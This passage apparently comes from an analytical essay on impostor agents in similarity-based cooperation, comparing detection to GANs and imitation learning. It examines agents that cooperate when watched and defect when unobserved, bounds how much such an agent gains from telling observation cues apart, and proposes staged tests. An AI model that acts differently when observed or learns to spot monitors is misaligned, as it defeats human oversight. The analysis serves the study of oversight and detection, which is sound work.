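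The obvious defense is to retrain the detector, because a frozen one lasted only about 300 steps against the language-model student. But updating an agent changes its policy. In the threshold example, an agent that changes $\theta$ becomes less similar to every agent that has not changed, and they cooperate less. A GAN's detector can change at every step without this penalty. Cooperators would have to update together or exclude recent changes from the comparison, which impostors could exploit. Keeping old detectors alongside new ones, as Cai and colleagues kept old answers, would at least prevent old disguises from working again.

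Genuine agents can share what they observe, which a GAN's detector usually cannot do. If partners have lasting identities, one recorded defection can end an impostor's gains, and evidence from small differences accumulates over many independent encounters. If an impostor can easily discard its identity, partners meet it as a stranger each time, and the table above again applies to every encounter.

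### When the impostor becomes a cooperator

A hoverfly can look exactly like a wasp without having a sting, so its appearance can deceive birds about whether it is dangerous. Cooperation, however, is itself behavior, so an impostor that copies all of a cooperator's behavior has to cooperate, which leaves nothing to detect and does no harm.

Total variation distance makes this argument exact even for imperfect imitation, because it limits how much the probability of any event, including defection, can differ between two agents. If an impostor's complete behavior is within 0.02 of a cooperator's, it defects at most two percentage points more often. Convergence would therefore be a success here, although it is a defeat for a bird or a bank. The distance must be measured over the agents' complete behavior, and a detector's failure to tell them apart does not establish that it is small. Rare defections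 can also still cause large losses. One extra defection per thousand encounters, at a loss of 10,000, adds an average loss of 10 per encounter.

The harder case is an agent that cooperates whenever others can observe it and defects when they can't. Its distance from a cooperator is zero on the observed behavior, so no detector can catch it there, however powerful the detector is or however many observations it pools. The theorem about full imitation still holds, but the detector was comparing only part of the behavior. An agent can behave this way without any plan to deceive. GAIL's loss covers only recorded states, so a policy that matches the teacher perfectly on those states gets no training signal about the others and could do anything in them.

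How much such an agent can gain depends on how well it can tell when it is observed. Let $f$ be its rate of defection under observation, $h$ its rate otherwise, and $\nu$ the total variation distance between the cues it receives in the two situations. Its choice can depend only on those cues, so

$$h \le f + \nu.$$

If $\nu$ is 0.1 and the agent defects in 1% of observed encounters, it can defect in at most 11% of unobserved ones. If the cues always reveal the observer, $\nu$ is 1 and the agent could defect in every unobserved encounter without violating the inequality. Observers can also keep $f$ low by watching for long enough. An agent that mistakes 5% of observed encounters for private ones, and defects in those, has a 95% chance of being seen to defect within 59 observed encounters.

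The roles are now reversed. The agent is the detector, looking for signs of an observer, and the observer is the mimic, trying to make the encounter look like an ordinary one with nobody watching. The results about GANs apply here too. An observer whose method never changes resembles a frozen mimic, and an agent with enough labeled examples could train a new detector against it.

Similarity-based cooperation offers one way around this problem, because Oesterheld and colleagues define similarity by comparing policies rather than records of past behavior. A partner with a copy of the policy could run it in situations of its own choosing, much as the first version of Turing Learning let detectors control what the target responded to. The partner could then stage private situations instead of waiting for them to occur. The inequality still holds, but $\nu$ now measures how easily the policy can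 tell a staged situation from a real one.
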